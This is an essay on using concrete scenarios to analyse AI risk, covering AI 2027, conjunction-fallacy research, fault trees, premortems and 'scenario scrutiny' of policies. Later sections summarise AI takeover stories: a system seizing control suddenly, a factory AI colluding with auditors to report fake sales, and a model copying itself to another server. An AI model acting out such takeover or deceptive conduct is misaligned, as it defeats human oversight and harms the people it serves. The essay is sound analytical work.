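# The Case for Concrete Scenarios in AI Risk Analysis

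## What a concrete AI scenario is and the main objection to it

A concrete scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future, with named kinds of actors, dates or an order of events, and causes that link each step to the next. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) write such accounts, or act them out in exercises, to work out how things could go badly wrong and what might prevent it. They took the method from other fields, such as economics, policy research and business, where people have long built scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, identifies plausibility and internal consistency as the qualities scholars expect of a scenario.

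The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. In this story, told with specific dates, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research, races a Chinese rival and has AI that beats humans at every task by the end of 2027. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI systems wipe out humanity, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

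### Forecasts, threat models and fiction

One AI risk is that a foreign state steals the weights of a leading model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

A probability forecast gives the probability of the theft, say 10% by the end of 2027, but doesn't describe how it happens. Real forecasts also give a number without describing the events behind it. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, cites a large expert survey whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047.

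A threat model describes the mechanism in general terms, without dating the events. For example, rival states want an AI company's model weights, and the company's security can stop criminals but not a state. The forum LessWrong, where much of this writing appears, treats threat models and concrete scenarios separately. Its wiki entry *AI Risk Concrete Stories* covers narratives that make abstract risks more tangible, and refers readers elsewhere for threat models.

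A scenario has to give the theft a date, which raises questions that the 10% figure and the general mechanism leave out. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership thinks in mid-2026 that it can perhaps steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. It must therefore choose between stealing the current model now and waiting for a better one that it may not be able to steal.

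The boundary between scenario and forecast is blurry in *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their story a best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy. Most scenario writers claim less. *Polyscene* (2026) describes scenario planning as a practice in which analysts typically write three to five different futures and prepare for each without trying to forecast which will come. The stronger claim has also caused confusion, because a story has to give one date even when the forecast behind it spreads probability over decades. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

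In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview on jasmi.news, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the complaint that *AI 2027* is "just sci-fi". He answered that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, while he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would actually happen. He thinks fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He had seen both approaches at an early workshop held by the think tank AI Impacts. Some participants, including him, wrote timelines that began in the present and attached dates to events, while others given the same assignment wrote about a day in somebody's life in 2035.

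This test depends only on what the writer was attempting, not on whether the attempt succeeded or how the scenario is written. Scott Alexander, a blogger on the team, rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, though Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about imminent AGI, argues that the scenario persuades mainly through its writing. He calls it a work of fiction and complains that it never gives a probability for each of the unlikely events in its plot. He and Kokotajlo can both be right, because readers may believe a sincere prediction for the wrong reasons if it reads like a thriller.

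### The objection from added detail

Put in full, the main objection is that every detail a writer adds makes a story less probable, and the same detail often makes it more convincing. The first half is arithmetic. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. This conjunction rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, even when B would cause A.

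The second half is psychology, and the classic evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but the forecasters who saw it gave it more than three times the probability. An oil question at the same congress and a flood question they put to students showed the same pattern.

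| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland and relations suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000: 2.2% | California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

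(The figures are geometric means, and all the events were to happen in 1983.)

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause than how likely the two are together. The first probability is higher, which raises their estimate of the second. Another of their problems isolates the effect of the causal link. They asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option cannot be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%. This is awkward for scenario writers, because causal links between steps are part of what makes a scenario concrete.

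Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and errors of reasoning, used the finding to criticize futurists in *Burdensome Details* (2007). He argues that people accept a story as a whole, so good evidence for one part seems to support the rest. He imagines someone describing a slide into nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an international control agreement and an arms race follows, and asks how the speaker knows it will be China. Each detail needs its own justification. He thinks the Istanbul forecasters should have recoiled at the word "and" and cut their estimate for the detailed version by a factor of at least four. The detailed version's average estimate was about 3.4 times the bare version's, so dividing it by 3.4 would only make the two equal, and the detailed version should be lower.

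However, the experiment does not show which of the two estimates was wrong. No forecaster saw both versions, so no individual broke the rule, but the groups were inconsistent with each other. The detailed question may have inflated one estimate, or people given the bare question may have guessed too low because they could not think of a reason for a rupture. Probably some of both happened. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, since he also suggests that the forecasters might have done better by thinking up possible reasons for the superpowers to break off relations, which would have been a small exercise in scenario writing.

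### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky's second argument is about how people use stories they already know. When he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that responding this way is a mistake, even though nobody believes the films are true.

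Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing storytelling from forecasting. He borrows an observation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, because they would be dull to watch, although that outcome may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat the robots. He thinks correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a story has no room for a probability distribution. The author has to decide what is behind a door even if the character doesn't know.

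When a problem has a vast number of possible answers, most of the work is narrowing them down to a few that deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work and let a screenwriter choose. Yudkowsky argues that people then treat the film like a historical case, saying "but didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if they were discussing a medieval city-state. He admits to having done this himself. He once defended a technologically advanced character's poor performance in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying the man had lost most of his hardware, before realizing that the man didn't exist.

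The charge that entertainment dictates the plot is weaker against *AI 2027*, which was an attempt at prediction backed by months of research. The charge about probability distributions applies in full. The story has J.D. Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. When Sun asked how the team modelled politics, Kokotajlo said that nobody knows, that they had picked a best guess, and that readers shouldn't make much of it. That is a good answer, but a story can only include it in a footnote. An author's sincerity also doesn't stop readers from treating a story as precedent. OpenBrain, the company in the story, is fictional, so "In *AI 2027* the safety team lost the argument" is a fact about what five people expected, and it deserves only as much weight as their reasons.

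### Two calculations

Suppose a scenario has ten steps and its author is good at this, so that each step is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is the product of the ten figures:

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ given A₁ to A₉) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

So even though each step is likely, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of being true. That chance is sensitive to the probability of each step, rising to 35% if each is 90% likely and falling to under 3% if each is 70% likely.

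Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages works only if each one is estimated given that the earlier stages have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, points out that once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Silver had probably been picturing the candidate he expected, not one who had already cleared four stages. Yudkowsky adds that people tend towards middling guesses, so anyone can push the estimated probability of any event towards zero by splitting it into enough stages. Commenters objected to his calling the method a fallacy, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament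 used it all the time. They have a point, because the multiplication is mathematically valid and the errors he describes are in the probabilities people choose.

Suppose thirty different stories all end with people losing control of AI. Each has a 1% probability, and no two can both come true. The chance that one of them comes true is then 30 × 0.01 = 0.30. Losing control is 30% likely if the stories cover every route to that ending, and more likely if there are other routes. A reader could correctly judge each story 99% likely to be false and still be badly wrong to conclude that there is little to worry about.

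Marcus supposes that *AI 2027* needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. He multiplies these to get about 4 in 100 billion, and concludes that the chance of AI replacing humanity with domesticated human-like creatures within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. This is uncontroversial for the literal plot, and Kokotajlo himself calls the probability of "literally this scenario" extremely small. But the calculation doesn't cover other routes to human extinction, or a similar ending some years later, which is roughly where he goes wrong. Marcus himself writes that a late step would push the timeline back.

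Multiplying probabilities can estimate the likelihood of an outcome directly if every route to that outcome must include each step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, attempt this for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiply ten conditional probabilities, from 16% for running costs falling far enough to 95% for avoiding a severe depression, and get 0.4%. They concede that any ten-factor product is "almost fated" to be low, but argue that they avoided the two ways to cheat, which are ignoring parallel paths and using unconditional probabilities. The dispute is therefore over whether each step is necessary. It seems hard for machines to do nearly all human work without cheap, capable robots, which are one of the ten steps. It is much less clear that an AI system would need such robots to do great harm.

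The 30% is just as suspect, because it rests entirely on the 1% assigned to each story, and nothing in a story establishes its probability. Anyone can write thirty stories about anything, and if the true figure is 0.01% apiece, they add up to only 0.3%. Thirty versions of one story that differ only in the president's name must share the original 1%. Which stories exist also depends on who wrote them, and *Scenarios in Computing Research* quotes the scholar Selin's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political". Neither a story nor its improbability therefore establishes how likely its kind of ending is. That estimate has to come from something else, such as trends, past cases or an argument about the mechanism.

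Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios highly misleading as a main tool for assessing probability, but allowed that they can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. People who use scenarios to analyse AI risk claim more for them. They say that writing out the future period by period reveals failure paths that abstract argument had missed, meaning sequences of events by which a system, a safeguard or a policy ends in serious harm. It also tests plans, since a proposal that sounds sensible in outline may prove unworkable when somebody tries to write the months in which it works. Giving the roles to different players shows how governments and companies might react to one another, which a lone author can only guess. A dated story commits its writer to claims that others can check later, and Kokotajlo adds that two people who have each written one can find the exact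 point where their expectations diverge. A specific contingency also gives officials something to prepare for before anyone agrees on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues say defence planners already work this way.

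## Writing a scenario step by step to find overlooked failures

People who write AI scenarios to look for failure paths mostly follow the same procedure. They choose a starting point, usually the present, and write what happens over the next few months. Then they ask what each government, company and AI system in the story would do next, and use the answers to write the next period. Reviewers then point out steps they find implausible, and the writers revise the story and show it to them again.

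*Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a two-day online event that Kokotajlo planned around this loop with the researcher Katja Grace. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, since the idea was to write down whatever they had and improve it. They could also skip the writing and only criticize. Kokotajlo's examples of useful criticism were asking whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, and asking why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

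In an abstract argument, an international agreement can be a single premise. A writer who describes it step by step must decide which country proposed it, what the others got for signing, and how anyone would notice a data centre that breaks it. If the writer can't explain how anyone would notice, they have found a way the agreement could fail, in which one country signs, cheats and gets ahead.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected stories written in this way, mainly to check that abstract views about AI have some plausible concrete version, especially theories of extinction and proposals for avoiding it. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone should be able to describe one believable way it happens, and someone who believes that a particular scheme will prevent this should be able to describe how the scheme works in one believable case. The organizers also hoped to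 develop better intuitions, notice recurring themes and build a collection that others could use. They wanted to cover a wider range of possible futures too, because people who picture only one or two will have a biased view.

The method doesn't serve that last aim very well. AI Impacts had no systematic way to choose which stories to draft, so the range of stories depended on who took part and what they chose to write. The rule for when to stop is also weak. Writers were to keep revising until complaints about realism died down, which happens when a story is realistic but also when the critics run out of knowledge or patience.

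### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the same approach on a much larger scale for *AI 2027*. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and the "race" ending came first. They then wrote the "slowdown" branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts.

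In one thread of the story, the result of one period becomes a problem in the next. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 is speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 50%. China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights, so OpenBrain's executives start to worry about security, which can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. They work on keeping out criminal gangs and insiders, but a defence against foreign states is a long way off, and by the middle of the year Chinese intelligence is preparing a theft. Someone who studied automated research and company security separately could easily miss that progress in the first makes the second more urgent.

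AI 2027 gives this kind of discovery as a reason for writing out a complete scenario. Its authors say the process made them notice important questions and connections they hadn't considered, and sometimes realize that a possibility was more or less likely than they had thought. They compare it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing even though nobody can predict such a war. It's plausible that writing the scenario helped them, but this is their own account, and no second team spent the same months on abstract argument to provide a comparison.

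Writing a scenario step by step also carries early mistakes forward. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and each gain depends on the gains before it. AI 2027 says that the forecast becomes substantially more uncertain at this point, and that the climb from matching a research engineer to beating all humans at everything could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower than written. If the speed-up chosen for early 2026 is wrong, everything after it is a response to something that didn't happen. Starting again from scratch probably helped, because by then the writers knew which early guesses the rest of the story depended on.

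### How people overlook missing causes

Listing the ways a system could fail is much quicker than writing a scenario. Engineers make such lists with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. But people are bad at noticing when a branch is missing, as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start.

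The psychologists showed 93 college students a tree with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, did the same with trees missing three of the named branches. In the instructions, the psychologists warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

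Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", giving that branch its original share plus the shares the first group gave to the removed branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far short its share fell, both for the students and for professional mechanics who later did the same task.

| Who judged | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it did receive |
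|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students assigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. When the tree omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches, their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall than people who saw the full tree did. Similarly, an analyst who forgets some of the routes to an AI disaster may underestimate how likely it is.

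The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, but they did a little better than that suggests. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned 38% of failures to the three branches that the other mechanics didn't see. The other mechanics moved about 41% of that amount into "other", while students with the same branches missing moved only 16%. Expertise seems to have helped, though only 29 mechanics took part, and those with missing branches still failed to account for more than half of the missing failures, even in their own trade.

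The abstract of *Fault Trees* reports that adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects on people's judgments, although splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. If the same is true of AI risk, a scenario writer gains more by finding a missing branch than by describing a familiar one more fully.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow later tested why people miss the gaps. They examined whether the missing causes simply don't come to mind, whether people are unsure which branch a cause belongs under, and whether it matters how credible the task seems. They found that failing to think of the missing causes was a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the categories made it worse in some cases.

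These experiments compared people's estimates with other people's, not with records of real breakdowns. The students who saw the full tree may have given too much weight to its branches just because they were shown. The experiments also provide no evidence about remedies. A person who forgets the ignition system when looking at a diagram may well forget it when writing a story about a car.

### Supposing that the plan has already failed

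The best evidence on remedies comes from the premortem, an exercise in which a leader tells a team that its plan has failed spectacularly. Each member separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader uses it to strengthen the plan.

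The psychologist Gary Klein described the technique in a 2007 article that cited a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). In that study, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened came up with about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered an event that might happen. Klein wrote that imagining the event had happened improved people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*. However, *The premortem*, a short review of the research, points out that Mitchell and her colleagues never assessed the quality of the reasons. The extra reasons could all have been bad ones.

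*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) describes an experiment in which 178 university students used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The experiment measured their confidence in the plan. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students who imagined failure also regained the most confidence after coming up with solutions. Losing confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought. Plans often are, but nobody carried this one out, so the result doesn't show which students' confidence was most accurate.

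Gallop and Bischoff (2016) compared the quality of the risks found through brainstorming and the premortem. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed better changes to the plan.

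The torpedo plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams had named the serious, hard-to-predict problems that people had missed at the time. The premortem teams did better at this too. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring accuracy, but it covers only one project and, judging by team size, roughly 17 to 25 teams.

Finding a problem is also easier than acting on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. In their premortems, the teams found an average of 17.8 different reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent these failures. Many of the reasons were about complexity, such as too many levels, but few teams then simplified their game.

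None of this tests scenario writing directly. A premortem fixes the failure first and collects separate reasons for it, while *AI 2027* was written forwards and, by its own account, with no ending in mind. The premortem results fit better with the exercise AI Impacts wanted, where someone starts from extinction and looks for a believable way to get there. Engineers can also draw on many past weapons projects when they imagine what might go wrong with a torpedo. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI that is smarter than people, so the benefit could be smaller. But people who know less about a subject may have more to gain from a method that makes them keep looking.

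### Asking the public to write

A team can miss a failure because none of its members has experienced anything like it. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) argues that this is a common problem with official assessments of AI's effects. Experts tend to overlook harms outside their own lives. European law leaves much of this assessment to the companies that provide the technology, and they may concentrate on the risks least disruptive to their business. The required assessments also cover only known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

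Their alternative is to have many different people write stories, including developers, ordinary users and members of marginalized groups. Participants first learn what the technology can and can't do, how it is changing, and what makes a good story. Each then writes alone about the technology's future effects. Afterwards, the researchers may ask participants how to prevent the harm or what they think of a proposed policy. The researchers identify every effect in the stories, count how often each comes up and, if the sample is large enough, link particular worries to the writers' backgrounds. Kieslich and colleagues developed the method over three peer-reviewed studies on topics including AI in the news, personal chatbots and the effects of regulation.

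The method produces a catalogue of the harms that people foresee. This tells researchers how many worries people have and how varied they are, but not which will come true. The method also changes two things at once, because it asks a wider group of people and has them write stories. The wider group could account for most of the harms identified, since the same people might have come up with just as many by simply listing their worries.

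Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their introduction will steer the stories participants write. An introduction that leaves out a risk could have the same effect as a fault tree with a missing branch. The method also seems better suited to everyday harms than to AI takeover. Someone who uses a chatbot for companionship knows things about loneliness and dependence that its developers may not, but probably has no special insight into how a model might copy itself to another server.

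*Scenarios in Computing Research*, which Kieslich and Diakopoulos also worked on, reviewed ten years of papers that use scenarios to explore new technology. Of the 59 papers, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The total number of papers per year rose from an average of two in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. The review identified five purposes for scenarios, including anticipating threats, learning what users need and provoking ethical reflection. The method's growing popularity among computing researchers is weak evidence that the threats they found were real.

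### Stories that are wrong in the details

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written some of the best-known stories of AI failure, has suggested several reasons why there aren't more of them. One is that any detailed story someone can write in a reasonable amount of time will look obviously wrong to a reader with the right background. He thinks this is demoralizing, especially for writers who expect people to dismiss their whole view over the mistake, so it's safer to write something vague.

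The procedure needs readers who challenge individual steps. Suppose a security expert says that the theft in a story couldn't happen as written. If the writer can find several other ways the model weights could leak, the ending is still plausible and the mistake was minor. If there are no other ways, the expert has ruled out this path to failure, which is also useful to know. The danger is that a writer attached to an ending will keep revising the story to preserve it, making it harder to criticize but no more likely.

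Critics can also push a story in the wrong direction. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page about the story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where an AI system called Sable brings humanity to ruin, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect the real future to be full of strange details that nobody would believe in a story. Someone in 1925 would have struggled to follow an account of social media and obesity, let alone believe it. They call their own story more plausible than the real future will be, and therefore less realistic. If they're right, writers who revise until nobody complains will tend to remove the surprises, including some overlooked failures.

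### One route among many

Yudkowsky and Soares present their story as one arbitrary route among many to the same endpoint, not as a forecast of events. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write. They argue that the endpoint is predictable because almost all routes lead there, but that the details are as unpredictable as the weather a month from now.

This is a good answer to someone who objects to a detail. But it is a claim about the proportion of routes that end in ruin, and one story can show at most that such a route exists. They say that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing. That would be true if the stories were a random sample. If fewer than 74% of all routes ended in ruin, ten random ones would all do so less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). For a hundred random routes, the threshold is 97% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). But authors choose which stories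 to write, and a hundred chosen to illustrate ruin will all end that way whatever the true proportion is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch three other ways such a story could begin. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning makes AI much more general. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads through the economy while people patch its faults, until one ordinary day it becomes able to push humanity aside. These openings differ in how powerful AI arrives, but they share the assumptions that it becomes strong enough to take over and that nobody has managed to give it the right goals. Given both assumptions, the ending is hard to avoid.

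So the story assumes that the routes converge without providing evidence that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less agree, saying that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than on the details of the story. A reader who doubts that AI is hard to align would do better to read those arguments, because nothing that happens to Sable will settle the question.

Yudkowsky and Soares also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story with a good ending. In their experience, these stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. This is a better test, because a convincing counterexample would count against them. The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* is one candidate, though they would probably reply that it makes alignment too easy. They may be right, but whether an optimistic story is realistic then depends on the same alignment arguments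 that the doubter already rejects.

### Comparing takeover stories

Comparing different stories is a more systematic way to find what each one assumes. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover by asking which crucial decisions people make in each, how much competitive pressure those people face, what the AI must be able to do to take over, and how well people can correct its behaviour with short-term fixes.

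Fast and slow stories need different assumptions. In a fast story, one AI system becomes so capable so quickly that nobody has time to respond. Its author has to defend the sudden jump in ability but doesn't need to say much about how companies and governments behave. In a slow story, people use badly aligned systems for years, often with plenty of warning, and the author has to explain why they don't stop. The usual explanation is that these systems make money and anyone who gives them up falls behind competitors.

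The table compares one fast story with two slow ones.

| Story | Pressure to keep using AI | What the AI must be able to do | How well short-term fixes work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system takes over suddenly | Matters little after release | Overpower everyone, starting from almost nothing | There is no time to try them |
| People gradually hand over decisions | Quite strong | Nothing special, because people give it power | Partly |
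| People patch AI after a series of small disasters | Somewhat strong | Seize sensors and equipment by force, from inside the economy | Less well than in the gradual story |

In both of Christiano's slow stories, AI spreads through the economy while people correct its mistakes. But the story with small disasters has visible warnings, such as a factory that colludes with its auditors to report sales it never made, and people work hard to respond. For everyone to die anyway, the AI has to be harder to correct. Christiano has said that in this story society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the alignment problem is somewhat harder than he expects. Someone who read only this story could easily miss both assumptions.

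Clarke and Martin describe a general trade-off. If people decide wisely and face little pressure, a disaster requires more capable AI or AI that is harder to correct. But AI that people can hardly correct will probably cause trouble early, and they may then decide not to build anything more dangerous. A slow disaster is therefore most believable when fixes work well enough to reassure people and then stop working. Clarke and Martin also think it unrealistic that people would deploy far more powerful AI after a long run of worsening accidents. They compare this to a history in which the superpowers used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so might have helped them.

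The comparison also helps authors find paths they hadn't imagined. Clarke and Martin came up with new takeover stories by varying the four characteristics and looking for combinations that nobody had written about. They warn that they may have misinterpreted some of other people's stories. They also chose the four characteristics themselves. If a disaster depended on a fifth, the fault-tree experiments suggest that most people looking at the table wouldn't notice it was missing.

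## Testing a plan by writing out how it would unfold

The same step-by-step writing can start from a proposal instead of a disaster. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, named this method "scenario scrutiny" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and sees where they get stuck.

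At each step the writer asks what happens next, and then whether the world is in equilibrium. The group uses "equilibrium" to mean that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a company in the story could get ahead by breaking an unenforced rule but doesn't, the writer has to explain why. The explanation can be ignorance or a failure to coordinate, as long as it's explicit.

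One commenter objected that this standard "goes out the window" with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls don't seem to serve any national interest. Allowing for explicit reasons only partly answers this, because a writer who says that a president will act on impulse would still have to guess what that impulse will be.

### What the writer is supposed to notice

Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may not have thought about which countries would vote, or on what. The AI Futures Project calls such phrases "applause lights" because everyone approves of them and they commit the speaker to nothing. It adds that some calls for multinational development do have content.

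"Beat China to AGI" is a real goal, but it leaves out what America would do after winning. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do if it got there first and China, a year behind, declared a national emergency. America could spend the year hacking Chinese AI projects, license the technology to China to appease it, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These policies are very different, and people who agree on winning the race may disagree about all of them.

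Other proposals rely on an analogy that fails when the scenario is written out. Retraining programmes seem a sensible response to AI because earlier waves of automation moved workers into new jobs. If AI can do all office work, including research, displaced workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to say whether there are enough of these jobs and how long the automated researchers would take to develop good robots. Someone who expects that to take thirty years could still defend retraining, but both sides would know that they disagree about how soon good robots will arrive.

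The question about incentives is meant to catch optimistic assumptions, for example that countries will keep to an AI agreement when they could gain by breaking it. The group also suggests red-teaming a finished scenario with questions such as "What if alignment is much harder than expected?" or "What if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator?"

### A pause that nobody could check

The most useful example comes from the group's own drafts, in which the writers wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without a way to verify it, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American push for Covid vaccines.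 They say this changed their real policy priorities too.

Writing out Plan A as a story revealed a deadline for starting work on treaty verification. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander says the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. A government that wants to sign a deal in 2029 therefore has to start work on them by 2027 or 2028, before there is any deal to verify. Anyone who has worked on arms control knows that a treaty needs verification, but it's easy to agree with that and still miss the deadline.

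This is one anecdote from people promoting the method, and a good checklist might have produced the same result. I still consider it better evidence than a general report that writing helped, because it describes the specific mistake and what they did about it.

### Where liability fits in

The last kind of weakness the AI Futures Project describes is that a plan can miss the main problem. Its example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. If 2027 goes as it does in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain will be using a system called Agent-4 to do its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether it is aligned, and a Chinese competitor will be two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. The group can't see how a liability law passed in 2026 would resolve this, though it may have prevented some risky public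 releases earlier.

The example is a little unfair to liability, because it begins after liability would have had most of its effect. Companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay damages, so any effect would show up in 2025 and 2026, when OpenBrain was deciding how much to spend on testing and security. But a company only expects to pay if it expects courts to be working after the disaster. Liability therefore seems best suited to serious disasters after which people can still sue and courts can still enforce judgments.

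The group accepts this kind of reply. Someone whose main worry is criminals misusing AI can write a scenario in which the courts survive and liability works, and people can then debate which scenario is more plausible. The group also accepts that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. It proposes a different test for these policies: find a scenario where the policy changes the outcome, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the main story to get there.

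Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 20%, and a quarter of that comes from careless public releases. If liability halves this part, the total falls to 17.5%. That reduction would be well worth having, but it wouldn't appear in a scenario about the single most likely disaster. Scenario scrutiny suits what the group calls grand plans, but it can easily undervalue a policy that helps a little in many different futures.

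### Opposite plans can both pass

The AI Futures Project says that a plausible success story is necessary but not sufficient. It compares the story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client shouldn't hire a firm just because it has a blueprint, but asking for one makes unrealistic bids easier to spot.

A success story isn't sufficient because it shows only that the plan could work. Racing to superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) has a success story too. If alignment turns out to be easy, the leading company builds a superintelligence that does as it's told, and a treaty would only have caused delay. Someone could write this future as carefully as the AI Futures Project wrote its pause. The choice between the two plans depends on how likely alignment is to be easy, which can't be determined from either story.

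Failure is more informative, though not conclusive. A writer may give up on a good plan because they don't know enough about chips or Chinese politics to see how it would work.

### The largest attempt so far

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a full-length scenario for its own recommendations. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the core of the plan as an arms control deal, an old and simple idea that the team tries to work out how to implement.

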